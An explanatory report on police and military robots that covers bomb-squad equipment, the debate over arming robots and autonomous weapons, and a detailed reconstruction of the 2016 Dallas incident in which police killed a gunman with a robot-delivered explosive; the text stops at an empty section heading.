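# Police and Military Robots: Taking Risks Without Gaining the Authority to Kill

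## What does it mean to let a robot take the risk but not the decision to kill?

Police and military robots are uncrewed machines that go where it would be dangerous to send a person. They inspect suspected bombs, search buildings and approach people who may be armed. Bomb-disposal robots appeared in Northern Ireland in the 1970s and came into wide American use in the 1990s, according to the public broadcaster WGBH (2016). A person steers most of them remotely. Until July 2016 no American police force had deliberately killed anyone with a robot. Since then legislators, police chiefs, manufacturers and civil-liberties groups have argued over whether a machine that police buy to keep people out of danger may also hurt or kill.

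Two standoffs in the summer of 2016 illustrate the argument. On 12 June, a man in Maine shut himself in his home and, police alleged, threatened to kill himself if they came in. After several hours, a sheriff's deputy steered a small tracked robot into the house with a cellphone for him. Officers learned through the robot's sensors that he was in his bedroom, then broke the window and forced him out of the door. They did not need tear gas, the Bangor Daily News (2016) reported. Less than four weeks later, police in Dallas sent another remote-controlled robot, carrying a bomb, down a hallway toward a man who had shot dead five officers, and the explosion killed him. Members of the SWAT team, the department's tactical unit, have since said they told him the robot was bringing a phone, according to iNFOnews.

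The hardware does not explain the difference between Rosie and the Dallas robot, although they came from different makers. The year before Dallas, San Jose police used a Remotec robot to take a phone and a pizza to a man who was threatening suicide. The Dallas robot was also a Remotec, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh noted in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). In all three cases a person steered the robot so an officer did not have to approach. The Dallas case differed in what the robot carried and what the police chief had ordered.

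### The machines and the terms

There is no agreed definition of a robot. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt the common one, a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world, but they also quote scholars who doubt that a good legal definition exists. People who draft laws need a simpler definition. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* covers any device that can move and that works at a distance from its operator "based on commands or in response to sensor data", which includes both machines that someone drives with a joystick and machines that find their own way. The bill was still pending in July 2026, according to the law firm Mintz in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

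Ground robots travel on wheels, tracks or legs, unlike drones, which fly. They range from the 1.2-pound Throwbot to the BatCat, a 39,000-pound machine that Los Angeles police can use to lift vehicles and batter buildings. The New York City Police Department's policy for tactical robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), describes three mid-sized ones: a 70-pound four-legged robot that officers call Digidog, a 58-pound tracked PackBot whose arm can lift up to 44 pounds, and the 25-pound Avatar.

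All three robots are teleoperated, which means a person steers them from a distance and makes every decision about what they do. In New York, the operator stands at or near the scene with a rugged tablet and a joystick or hand controls, watching live video. A robot is autonomous to the extent that it pursues a goal without such direction. Isaacs and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision even when the driver steers toward an obstacle, robots that travel to a chosen point while an operator watches and can override them, and patrol robots that nobody supervises. The same robot may work in several of these ways on different jobs.

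The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower. The Pentagon defines it, in a definition Just Security quotes, as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that such definitions depend on the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is. So a robot dog that climbs stairs unaided is not an autonomous weapon, and attaching a gun does not make it one as long as a person picks the target and fires.

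The California statute that FindLaw reproduces defines deadly force as any force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury. Force can therefore be deadly whatever instrument is used, and even if the victim survives. Police use less-lethal force, such as tear gas, electric shocks or impact rounds, to incapacitate a person or drive them out without killing them, but it can still be fatal. Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, a type of electric stun weapon.

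### Task, payload and authority

People who argue about police and military robots tend to treat the job a robot does, the things it carries and the power to order force as one issue.

The robot's job is to go where it is dangerous. ACEP's *Tactical Use of Robots in a Barricaded Suspect / High Risk Arrest* (2020), an emergency physician's account of one police call-out, gives a typical example. Several suspects in a Midwestern drug house had ignored loudspeakers for hours. Police call them barricaded suspects, meaning people, often armed, who shut themselves in and refuse to surrender. Officers escorted a bomb squad's robot about 150 yards down an alley, and the robot took a telephone to the door so that no officer had to. One suspect stepped out to get the phone, negotiations began, and police arrested three people without injury.

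A robot's payload, meaning whatever it carries or has mounted on it, largely determines what it can do to a person. The NYPD uses the word for equipment such as gas and radiation detectors, but it applies equally to a telephone, a gas canister or an explosive charge. Payloads cannot always be classed as simply harmless or harmful. In 2016 Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to take a gun away from a suspect. Popular Science's *Los Angeles County Sheriff’s Robot Grabs Gun From Suspect* contrasts this with the deliberate killing in Dallas, while Isaacs and colleagues list it under police use of force. Both readings are fair, because the robot took hold of an object but did so in order to overpower a man. A case from Albuquerque is less ambiguous. VOA reported that a police robot released chemical munitions into a motel room where an armed suspect had barricaded himself, and that the suspect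 surrendered. Police robots had therefore used force on people before Dallas, but had not killed anyone.

Lethal-decision authority is the power, held by a named person or rank, to order force likely to kill. In Dallas the police chief, David Brown, exercised it by ordering the SWAT team to send in the bomb-carrying robot, according to Good Morning America. Permission to deploy a robot is much narrower. In New York a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether the use of a tactical robot is appropriate, and that approval covers cameras, a loudspeaker and perhaps a gripping arm, but not hurting anybody. Michael Dorf, another law professor, observed in *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?* (2016), a column for the legal site Verdict, that a bullet needs one human act to cause harm, while a bomb robot needs two, because officers must send it and then detonate it. A rule about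 authority that covers only sending the robot therefore does not cover detonating the bomb.

### "Unarmed" and "a human decides"

To reassure the public about police robots, officials and companies can promise that the robot is unarmed or that a human makes the decisions. Although these promises sound alike, a robot can satisfy either without satisfying the other.

| | No weapon aboard | Weapon aboard |
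|---|---|---|
| **A person makes every decision** | The Maine robot with its cellphone | The Dallas robot with its bomb |
| **The machine acts without further human decisions** | A patrol robot that films a car park unsupervised | An autonomous weapon |

After Dallas, the artificial-intelligence professor Toby Walsh cautioned against science-fiction readings of the event because a human was operating the robot. He told Scientific American, in *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*, that in this sense it was no more a step toward killer robots than remote-controlled Predator drones were. Walsh is right about autonomy, but a Predator can carry missiles, and having a human pilot does not make an armed one harmless.

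A company can arm a robot while promising not to let it decide when to use force. In 2007 the manufacturer iRobot announced an alliance with Taser International to build a PackBot with a Taser on it. Joh recounts that an iRobot vice president said there was "no way" the company would let the robot use force on its own.

The word "unarmed" has a weakness of its own, which is that it describes a payload, and police can change a payload in minutes or hours. Nobody had designed the Dallas robot to harm people. Officers then attached about a pound of plastic explosive to it. The NYPD states that its tactical robots are "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry", and Dallas police could probably have written the same about theirs the day before. (The New York policy also rules out using the robots as weapons or to cause harm intentionally. Those are the words that would have mattered in Dallas.)

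Human control guards against a machine that picks the wrong target, but it does not stop a person from choosing to kill. It may not guard very well against the machine's mistakes either once software handles more of the task. Joh warns that requiring human approval means little if the person approving cannot tell how the robot reached its conclusion.

### How the line moves

Role drift is the gradual expansion of a tool's use beyond the purpose for which an agency bought or approved it. Robots can shift from use on objects to use on people, from less-lethal to lethal force, and from remote control to autonomy. Any of these shifts can happen without the others.

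Bomb squads had long used robots to set small charges next to larger bombs, as Snopes (2016) noted, but the Dallas police did something new when they used a robot to kill a person with explosives. The Massachusetts Legislature's bill would still let police mount weapons on robots, along with disrupters, which fire water or a projectile to break a bomb apart before it can explode. Police could use them to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The bill contains no police exception for using them on a person, but a charge that destroys a door can also injure whoever is standing behind it.

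If police robots use Tasers often enough, someone will die, and Joh argues that anyone who authorises less-lethal force has implicitly accepted some lethal force. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the overuse of robots would be worse with less-lethal weapons than with lethal ones, because police see the stakes as lower and may use them in confusing scenes such as riots.

There is also a serious case that arming robots with Tasers could reduce killing. A Taser works only at short range, so an officer facing an armed person often cannot use one, but an officer steering a robot could. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who permit robots to use force might permit it only where it replaces lethal force with lesser force. Whether a robot with a Taser is a step toward killing or a substitute for a rifle depends on what the officers would have done without it.

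Features that assist a robot's operator could lead to autonomy. The ACLU foresaw robots that aim weapons without fine-tuned human control, leaving a person to approve or reject a shot that software had lined up. Isaacs and colleagues call fully autonomous police weapons a "non-starter". Joh stresses that the barrier is policy rather than engineering. But policy can be looser than people assume. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US military has no rule requiring a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack.

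In a single night, Dallas police went from using robots on bombs to using one against a person, and they went straight to deadly force. The robot had no autonomy, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prohibited what they did.

### Where people stand

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes any use of force by robots. The ban it called for in 2026 would cover both drones and ground robots, and would include pepper spray and Tasers as well as guns. An earlier EFF appeal also opposed force by remote-controlled robots. EFF's concern, which it raised in 2022, is that equipment police reserve for extreme cases ends up in everyday use. Isaacs and colleagues also see a strong case for never arming police robots. For places that arm them anyway, they propose stricter standards than human officers face and a weapon that stays locked until a supervisor approves.

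Others would allow lethal force by robot as a last resort. San Francisco's police proposed this in 2022, in a draft that allowed it only when there was a risk of loss of life, as TheBlaze reported in *San Francisco police seek approval to use robots to deploy lethal force*. The city's supervisors approved the idea and then reversed themselves. The ACLU took a similar position in 2016, accepting that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations but warning against making it more common.

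A third view is that if force is justified, the means do not matter. Dorf wrote in Verdict that if it would have been reasonable to shoot the Dallas gunman, it was reasonable to kill him with a robot. A commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise held that authority to use deadly force covers whatever form is necessary.

Dorf's argument is hard to fault, but it depends heavily on its "if" condition being met. Danger to the officer who shoots can help make a shooting reasonable, and police send the robot to remove that danger. Isaacs and colleagues argue that force may be justified in return when a suspect shoots at officers, but hardly is when the suspect shoots at a robot. Danger to bystanders, or to officers still within range, is different because the robot may do nothing to reduce it. Dorf, writing within a week of the killing, left open whether anyone in Dallas was in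 imminent danger when police decided to detonate, because the facts were not yet fully public.

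## How do bomb squads use robots, and which of their tools could hurt a person?

When British soldiers deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969, the army still sent one or two men to walk up to a bomb and work on it by hand, a method that had hardly changed since the nineteenth century. Bombers soon began targeting those men with booby traps and second devices. Seventeen Ammunition Technical Officers, the army's bomb-disposal specialists, and three other members of their teams died there, most in the early 1970s, according to a Cranfield University thesis, *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015).

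The crews asked for a machine that could approach bombs in their place, and in 1972 they got one. Its builders started with an electric three-wheeled garden wheelbarrow. Tracks soon replaced the wheels, but the robot kept the name Wheelbarrow, according to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7*. The robot was originally meant to drag car bombs to a safer spot, but crews quickly mounted disrupters on it instead, writes Barfoot (2018) in *The Evolution of Counter IED*. (Barfoot works for Chemring, which sells such equipment.) The army already had water-jet disrupters, but somebody had to set them up within centimetres of the bomb, a job the robot could now do.

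It is hard to say how many lives the robot saved. The Cranfield thesis argues that bomb disposal became safer mainly because the army changed how it thought about the bombers and made rules based on what it learned from each death.

Bomb robots have been used to place explosives almost from the start. A former bomb-disposal operator writes in *Goliath*, a post on the history blog Standing Well Back, that the early Wheelbarrow robots delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools. These charges were for destroying objects. A 1973 press cutting called one of the robots Goliath, after a tracked German vehicle that carried demolition charges in the Second World War, but the blogger found no mention of a link between the two machines in the official British history.

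### How many squads and robots there are

According to the FBI's podcast *Inside the FBI*, the US Army opened a course for civilian bomb technicians in 1971 because the country faced a series of bombings and its police had no bomb technicians. That course became the FBI's Hazardous Devices School in Alabama. Every police or fire-service bomb technician in the country now completes a week of online training and six weeks at the school, then recertifies every three years.

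The National Bomb Squad Commanders Advisory Board has represented squad commanders since 1998. Accredited squads had to have a robot by 2009, according to Police Magazine. Bundy's *Ground Robotics in the Public Safety Market* puts the number of accredited squads in 2013 at 466. The FBI's *Bombs Away* (2004) gives an older figure of 2,600 for the number of technicians.

David Heaven of the advisory board listed the squads' robots by model in *Presentation to the 2011 Ground Robotics Capabilities Conference* (Heaven, 2011). The figures add up to 614 robots, 451 of them from the Andros family. Twenty-three were Mark V-A1s, the model that Dallas police used in 2016, according to *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a note for the US Congress. The note also cites a report that the Pentagon gave law-enforcement agencies 479 bomb-disposal robots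 between 2006 and 2014. The two totals probably overlap, though it is unclear by how much. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the recipients of military robots in Texas ranged from Houston to small towns such as Nocona.

These counts are old, and agencies have kept buying robots. Seattle used a federal grant to buy its bomb squad a $360,000 four-legged robot, and the squad already plans to get a second, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* that the US Navy and Marine Corps have a deal for 34 large bomb-disposal robots.

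### A call, step by step

The San Diego County Sheriff's Department's *Bomb/Arson Unit Operations Manual* (2019) describes how technicians handle an ordinary call. They first find out where the object is and what it might be. They tell the commander at the scene that nobody should touch or move it, and recommend an evacuation if necessary. At least two technicians attend, and nobody else enters the cordon unless the bomb squad asks for them.

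The lead technician then examines the object, using a robot or drone if possible. Under the national guidelines that Heaven reproduced, a general-purpose bomb robot must be able to work at least 300 feet from its operator, run for two hours and clear a six-inch obstacle.

Technicians then X-ray the closed package to see what is inside, a step that Jay Henze, a former director of the FBI school, calls "our bread and butter." They often have to walk up to the package to do it. *Law Enforcement Ground Robots* (Heaven, 2015) reported that X-raying from a robot was still a challenge but becoming more common. San Diego keeps people at least 300 feet from the X-ray source while it is in use.

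The technicians use the images and any threat messages to decide whether to make the device safe where it lies or take it to a disposal site, perhaps inside a steel vessel that can contain a blast. They usually make it safe by disrupting it, which means separating its parts before they can function together.

San Diego's "last resort" rule on human approach depends on what is at risk. Technicians use remote methods, such as a robot or a hook and line, when only property is at risk, but when a life is in immediate danger they do whatever reduces the threat, which may mean walking up to the device. For car bombs, Heaven lists four remote methods, followed by "manual attack". Joe Davidson, an instructor at the school, explains in the podcast that a technician who goes forward may wear a suit weighing close to 100 pounds that dulls hearing, sight and movement. In trials with the Michigan State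 Police, even well-maintained robots often broke down, with failures including thrown tracks and broken arm gears.

Losing the robot is still much better than losing the technician. In North Carolina in 2013, ten improvised bombs in a suitcase went off when it was opened. The explosion damaged a robot, but using the robot may have saved a technician's life, according to the North Carolina State Bureau of Investigation's *SBI's Bomb Squad Using New Robots*.

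The procedure also protects everyone else, because the squad moves people away before it fires anything. Bomb-squad tools are not safe to use near people, and they are acceptable in a city street only because of the cordon.

### What the tools do

A manipulator is the robot's arm and gripper. On the Dallas model it can lift between 60 and 145 pounds, depending on how far it reaches. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* describes a smaller robot, Dragon Runner, whose arm can dig around a suspicious object, pick it up, or place a small charge beside it. An arm could crush a hand or knock someone over, but it moves slowly enough that a person who is free to move can step away. It is dangerous mainly because the operator can use it to put another object exactly where they want it.

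Some squads also fit their robots with powered spreaders and cutters, which open car doors and cut through hinges without explosives. These tools are suited to freeing people trapped in vehicles, but they could also severely injure them.

A disrupter is much closer to a gun. It fires a shot that separates the parts of a bomb, for example the battery from the explosive. The national guidelines require every general-purpose bomb robot to carry one that the operator can aim and fire remotely. Early disrupters worked from a few centimetres away, but Barfoot describes projectiles from the Iraq war that worked from 20 to 30 metres. A shot that can break up a bomb at that distance can also kill a person. In 2022, a disrupter that could also fire shotgun rounds set off a public dispute in Oakland, California.

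For car bombs, squads use larger explosive tools that burst the device or push it out of the vehicle, and these could kill anyone close by. Heaven reported in 2015 that squads were shifting from big expulsion charges toward precise disruption and disassembly. This shift reduces the damage from a routine call but does not remove explosives from the squad's stores.

Breaching charges open a door or a wall so that officers can get in. They may be smaller than those used on a car bomb, but a tactical team often fires them because somebody is on the other side, whereas a technician fires a disrupter after everyone has left. Blast and fragments can reach the person inside, and the team may only be guessing where that person is. Even so, a breaching charge is meant to make an opening, unlike the explosive used in Dallas, which was aimed at a man.

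A robot released gas in the Albuquerque motel, and James notes that robots have also delivered flash and smoke grenades. Unlike a disrupter, these less-lethal payloads have no use against a bomb, so a squad that loads its robot with gas has already started using the robot on people.

### Why so little has to change

An accredited bomb squad already has what police would need to kill someone with a bomb robot: an explosive, a person who can handle it, and a machine that can put it in the right place.

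San Diego's squad stores high explosives and blasting caps in its own magazines, along with explosives for the fire department's bomb squad and two federal agencies. Its technicians train for at least sixteen hours a month. The national definition of a robot fit for car bombs requires that the squad be able to get the robot off its truck, load it and move it to a target 300 feet away within 20 minutes. The guidelines call the disrupters and charges it might carry "weapon systems".

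The guidelines also define an uncrewed ground vehicle as one that "can have lethal or non-lethal mission modules", which reads strangely after Dallas. The board took this wording from a 2004 Pentagon plan, where it described military vehicles in general, so it would be unfair to read it as permission for police to arm robots. But the definition did not limit the robots to harmless payloads, and the board was still presenting it in 2015.

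It is unclear how far anyone had thought this through before July 2016. Just after the killing, one manufacturer acknowledged to The Intercept (2016) that its bomb-disposal robots could be adapted to hold weapons. Good Morning America reported that a source at the ATF, the federal agency that deals with firearms and explosives, had told ABC News that people had practised the method but never used it in the field. This claim rests on one unnamed source, with no details of who practised or where. If the source was right, the idea was already in circulation when the Dallas officers improvised the device.

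### How tactical teams came to borrow the robots

Bomb technicians accompany SWAT teams because a suspect may have wired a door with explosives or built bombs in the house. The SWAT team can then use the technicians' robot, which has cameras, can often carry sound both ways, and can open a door without putting an officer in front of it. Heaven noted in 2015 that cost was a factor for most squads, which makes it hard to justify buying a tactical team its own expensive robot when the bomb squad's sits idle between calls.

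Training brought the two groups closer. Jordan Clark, who directed the school at the time of the FBI podcast, says its tactical programme began after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Some technicians now train to work inside SWAT teams, and a separate course prepares them for scenes with both gunfire and bombs. Davidson describes pushing students "out of their comfort zone", because the slow, methodical approach they learned for a suspicious package may not suit a building with wounded people in it.

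In San Diego, the bomb squad's sergeant reports to the lieutenant of the Special Enforcement Detail, the sheriff's tactical unit. The squad offers robots and drones to tactical teams throughout the county, and its technicians may join SWAT officers serving a high-risk warrant. North Carolina's state bomb squad bought three robots with a $153,000 grant and planned to use them for hostage situations and violent barricaded suspects as well as bombs. The national guidelines included a proposed category of robot with spreaders and cutters, to be used for hostage rescue as well as pipe bombs and car bombs.

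Buyers may now assess a robot for both tactical and bomb squad work from the start. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security described a trial in El Paso of a robot dog with cameras and an arm. The programme manager mentioned both tactical teams deep inside buildings and bomb technicians checking hazardous areas, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026).

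Most of this borrowing has helped people, including suspects, as the telephone did at the Midwestern drug house. But the robot's other tools were acceptable because everyone could be evacuated before technicians used them, and nobody can evacuate the person inside a barricade. Technicians usually ask whether everyone is clear, but in a barricade that isn't enough to decide whether it is safe to fire.

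### What the profession tells its members

The advisory board's twelve voting members are the final authority on the profession's guidelines and standards, according to Bundy. The FBI's *Hazardous Devices Operations* states that the bureau publishes national standards for training state and local squads. In the board's 2011 and 2015 presentations, its representative covered range, battery life, disrupters and standard driving tests, but neither presentation included a rule about using a robot against a person.

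More certification might not have filled that gap. Accredited squads in the Dallas–Fort Worth area all follow the same guidelines, and each certified technician meets the FBI school's standard, according to the regional council's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD)* (NCTCOG). The training material that Dallas police released for the robot consisted of seven slides from 2003, Atlas Obscura reported.

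The Dallas killing prompted calls for rules. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff, told The Texas Tribune that the decision was reasonable given the threat to officers, and that departments needed new guidelines. James suggested that Congress could attach conditions to surplus military robots, or require agencies that take federal grants to have written policies. In 2023 Isaacs and colleagues still called the regulation of police robots "anemic".

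None of these documents establishes whether the advisory board, the FBI or the police chiefs' associations adopted a rule on robots and people after 2016. In 2019, San Diego's bomb squad was working from a manual that the department wrote to comply with the FBI school's standards. It covers old dynamite, underwater devices and static electricity. Its passage on tactical support makes robots available to SWAT teams but doesn't limit what the robots may do to a suspect. The manual is subordinate to the department's general policies, so a technician would have to look there for any such limit.

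## What happened in Dallas in July 2016?

Dallas police had no written rule on using a robot to bomb a suspect when Micah Johnson began shooting at officers on 7 July 2016. About 800 people had marched through the city centre to protest against the police killings of Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. About 100 officers were on duty, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*. Johnson was a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan. Just before 9 p.m., as the march was ending, he parked beside El Centro College, a downtown community college, got out with a rifle and opened fire.

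WFAA, a Dallas television station, reconstructed the attack in 2021 from police video and interviews with officers. Johnson first killed three Dallas officers, Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol and Patrick Zamarripa, near a street corner by the college. He then came round a pillar behind a transit police officer, Brent Thompson, and shot him dead. College police wounded Johnson as he tried to shoot his way in through a glass entrance, according to Police1's *Timeline*. He got in by another door, climbed to the second floor and killed a fifth officer, Sergeant Michael Smith, from a window. The attack injured nine other officers and two civilians.

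### The hallway

Officers followed a trail of blood up a stairwell and found Johnson around a corner near the end of a long corridor of classrooms. They had little cover except plasterboard, and rifle rounds went through it. (CBS News' *Damage Shown From Blast That Stopped Police-Killing Sniper* describes the blast damage that reporters saw in the second-floor corridor when they toured the scene the following week. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* mistakenly puts Johnson in the college's parking garage.)

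The college's police chief said Johnson fired about 200 bullets from that spot, but that figure is probably too high. The police were also shooting, and investigators collected about 200 shell casings, 118 of them from the hallway, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

*Standoff*, Jamie Thompson's (2020) book about the attack, describes how the SWAT team tried to make its position safer. The officers locked Kevlar panels into a chest-high wall and tore down a panel of ceiling lights to darken their end of the corridor. Jeremy Borchardt, who specialised in breaking through doors and walls, also posted a small robot in the hallway as a sentry. Its camera let the team move farther back and would give them an extra second or two if Johnson came out. The first robot in the corridor that night therefore reduced the danger to officers without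 threatening anyone.

A negotiator normally talks to a suspect by telephone from a safe room, but Larry Gordon, the SWAT team's negotiator, had to shout to Johnson from about 30 feet away and kept moving so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. Gordon says they talked for four hours. In the days after the attack, police chief Brown spoke of about two hours of negotiation, according to WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016). Gordon's figure seems more reliable because he did the talking and the body-camera footage fits a long conversation.

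The two men also disagreed about Johnson's state of mind. Brown thought Johnson seemed delusional, and said that he laughed, sang and asked how many officers he had hit. Gordon found Johnson "very lucid, very sane", but decided that he had come to die and would not surrender. Gordon had offered him a chance to speak to television crews, and Johnson had replied that he had said enough with his rifle. Ten years later, Gordon still thought using the robot was the right decision. He is a participant defending his colleagues, but he was also in the best position to judge whether more talking would help.

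### How the team arrived at a bomb

Brown told the SWAT team to find a creative way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. He left to brief the public, and by the time he came back the team had a plan. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," he said afterwards.

The officers had considered several other methods:

- Tear gas might have made Johnson come out shooting, and many of the officers had no masks with them.
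- A .50-calibre rifle could have fired through the walls, but the team did not know exactly where he was and could not be sure that students and teachers had all left.
- Officers could have come down through the ceiling or rappelled down the building, at great risk to themselves.
- Explosives could have brought a wall down on him or opened a hole for a sniper. Johnson heard Borchardt prying at a locked door nearby, and Borchardt stopped.
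- One of the team's robots had an arm that could hold a 12-gauge shotgun. It moved so slowly that Johnson might have disabled it before it fired.

The team also rejected waiting, because Johnson could have charged down the corridor at any moment.

Borchardt then thought of another robot, one that could carry explosives, which the ATF had lent the team a couple of months earlier. He had been using it to put small charges on doors so that officers did not have to stand at the threshold. He wondered about sending a robot with a bigger charge and setting it off beside Johnson.

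So "improvised" is only partly accurate. The bomb and the decision to use one on a person were new, but the team already had a robot that placed explosives, an operator used to working with them and a second robot that could hold a gun. Role drift in Dallas had begun when the team used a robot to place explosives on doors, for a good reason, some weeks before anyone thought of using the method on a man.

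Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. Borchardt wanted a pound of explosive, and the team usually worked in grams. As Thompson recounts the argument, Hertel worried that the blast wave would bounce off the walls and injure officers, that the team would have to pull back and could no longer contain Johnson, and that he would escape and kill more people if the device failed. Borchardt answered that they already had authority to use deadly force and did not have to use a gun. The department's general orders allowed officers in such a situation to use any available weapon, even a rock. Hertel eventually agreed, told the breachers to start building the device, and had them ask an explosives expert how much explosive to use and how far to withdraw.

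### The chief's decision and his reasons

Brown gave the final approval. By his own account, he asked how much explosive the team would use and told them not to bring the building down. "That was the extent of my guidance," he said, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). ExecutiveGov relayed a report that police had discussed the armed robot with an elected official before the detonation, but it did not name the official or describe what he or she said. The report, if accurate, is the only sign that anyone outside law enforcement knew of the plan in advance.

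Brown's main reason was his fear that Johnson "would charge us and take out many more" officers, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). Johnson had told negotiators that he wanted to kill more officers and that he had planted explosives. The claim about explosives was false, but police could not have known that during the night. Brown said that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him and that he would do it again.

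The police were in real danger, but it is less clear how much of it they could have avoided by moving. Borchardt had earlier urged his colleagues to retreat into the stairwell, where they would have had concrete-block walls for protection but a worse view. His biggest worry was that Johnson would slip out and kill someone else. Waiting would have meant relying on the officers around the floor to contain Johnson, possibly for many hours, and the published accounts do not show whether that would have worked.

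### The explosion

The officers put about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the robot and used a book from the college library to hold it steady. *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, 'Killer Robots'* (Dallas Observer, 2023) describes body-camera video in which the officers talk about having a second robot ready in case the first "goes down again".

Gordon kept asking Johnson open-ended questions while Borchardt drove the robot down the hall. Borchardt watched through its camera as Johnson crouched with his rifle up, then almost lay down in front of the robot. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pushed a backup detonator, and the bomb went off. This account fits Brown's later tally that 11 officers fired guns at Johnson and two used an explosive device.

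The blast killed Johnson and threw a wall and a door frame back several feet, but only slightly damaged the robot's arm. Brown also said that two students had hidden in the building during the standoff, too frightened to come out until the shooting stopped, and that police brought them out on Friday morning. The students were apparently still inside when the bomb exploded.

Sources disagree about when Johnson died. Police1 gives 1:28 a.m. on 8 July. *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (Lester, 2018) reports that Brown asked for a plan at about 2:30 a.m. and that the robot arrived within half an hour. The college police chief estimated that Johnson entered the hallway at 10 or 11 p.m. and hid there for about four and a half hours, which fits the later time better.

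### The promise of a telephone

According to iNFOnews, SWAT officers told The Dallas Morning News in January 2018 that they had said the robot would be carrying a phone. WFAA repeated the claim in 2021. The lie was plausible because police do use robots to take phones to people.

It is unclear how much the lie helped. Borchardt thought Johnson was bracing for officers to attack from behind the robot, so Johnson may not have believed the story about the phone. Lester suggests that Johnson might have recognised the machine from his time in Afghanistan. But as far as the accounts show, he let it come close without shooting at it, even though the team had rejected the shotgun robot because it expected him to shoot at that one.

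What happened in Dallas makes it harder to use robots in other negotiations. When deputies in Maine sent a cellphone into a house, or a bomb squad took a telephone to the door of a drug house, the tactic depended on the suspect believing that the robot carried only a phone. A suspect who knows about Dallas has reason to doubt that. He may shoot at the robot, refuse to go near it, or think an assault has begun. An officer can truthfully say that this robot is harmless, but the Dallas officers said much the same thing. People who are already frightened or paranoid might benefit most from a remote conversation, but they may also be the hardest to reassure.

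This harm is a prediction, and the accounts of Dallas do not include a later suspect who refused a phone because of the lie. Police often deceive suspects in a standoff, and many people in a crisis will never have heard of Micah Johnson. But the Dallas police still rely on the trust that their lie may have damaged. In 2023 a department spokesperson told the Dallas Observer that robots could help officers communicate with suspects and calm a situation through negotiation, though the bomb also remained an option.

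According to Popular Science's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*, Andros robots like the one used in Dallas have a two-way microphone, and police had used them in negotiations before. A department could promise never to arm the robots it uses for talking, but the promise would mean little if the department also had a similar-looking robot that carried bombs.

### Which robot it was

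The Intercept reported that the department at first refused to confirm which robot it had used. According to AlterNet (2016), the department's official statement on the Friday called it a Remotec F-5. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* suggested, based on older photographs of the department's robots, that it might be an Andros F6A or F6B. The following Monday, Brown identified it as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, which the department had bought in 2008 for about $151,000. His version is the most specific, and later accounts have mostly followed it.

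The purchase is harder to establish because Dallas also had robots from the 1033 program, through which the Pentagon passes surplus equipment to police. Vanian (2016), in *Here's What We Know About the Robot Used In the Dallas Shooting*, reported that the city had obtained at least three of these in April 2014, at $10,000 each. A correction to *Law Enforcement Robots Datasheet* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) explains that police do not pay for 1033 equipment. The $10,000 is what the military originally paid, and it is a much more plausible price for a small MARCbot than for a 790-pound Andros. Vanian also found a 2008 city document about buying a robot for no more than $207,671, which supports Brown's account.

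MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* nevertheless says that the robot came through the 1033 program, and cites social media screenshots that seem to show the department acquiring it in May 2016. This is probably a mix-up between two robots. The ATF loan was around the same time, so the screenshots may show the borrowed robot, though that is a guess.

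If Dallas bought the robot itself, as seems likely, the conditions James suggested for surplus military robots would not have applied to it.

### What the training records show

The department released twelve pages in response to a request for training materials. They contained the seven slides from 2003 and at least two pages of the screenshots. MuckRock found no sign in them that Dallas police had earlier considered arming the robot, and took this to confirm Brown's story.

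The slides are weaker evidence than they look. In the original request, *Dallas- Robot Info*, Guariglia (2016) asked about a robot from the 1033 program and gave its property number, so the response may not concern the robot that killed Johnson. The slides also predate the 2008 purchase by five years, so they can hardly show what the SWAT team was doing with door charges in 2016.

In response to a separate request, the department searched for any rules on using bomb-carrying robots against suspects and found none, not even a prohibition, according to Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It*. It also had no written doctrine for the Remotec model in general, though its use-of-force policy had three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and four on Tasers. The missing rules and the officers' own accounts make it likely that nobody had planned to bomb a suspect before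 that night.

### The grand jury and the missing records

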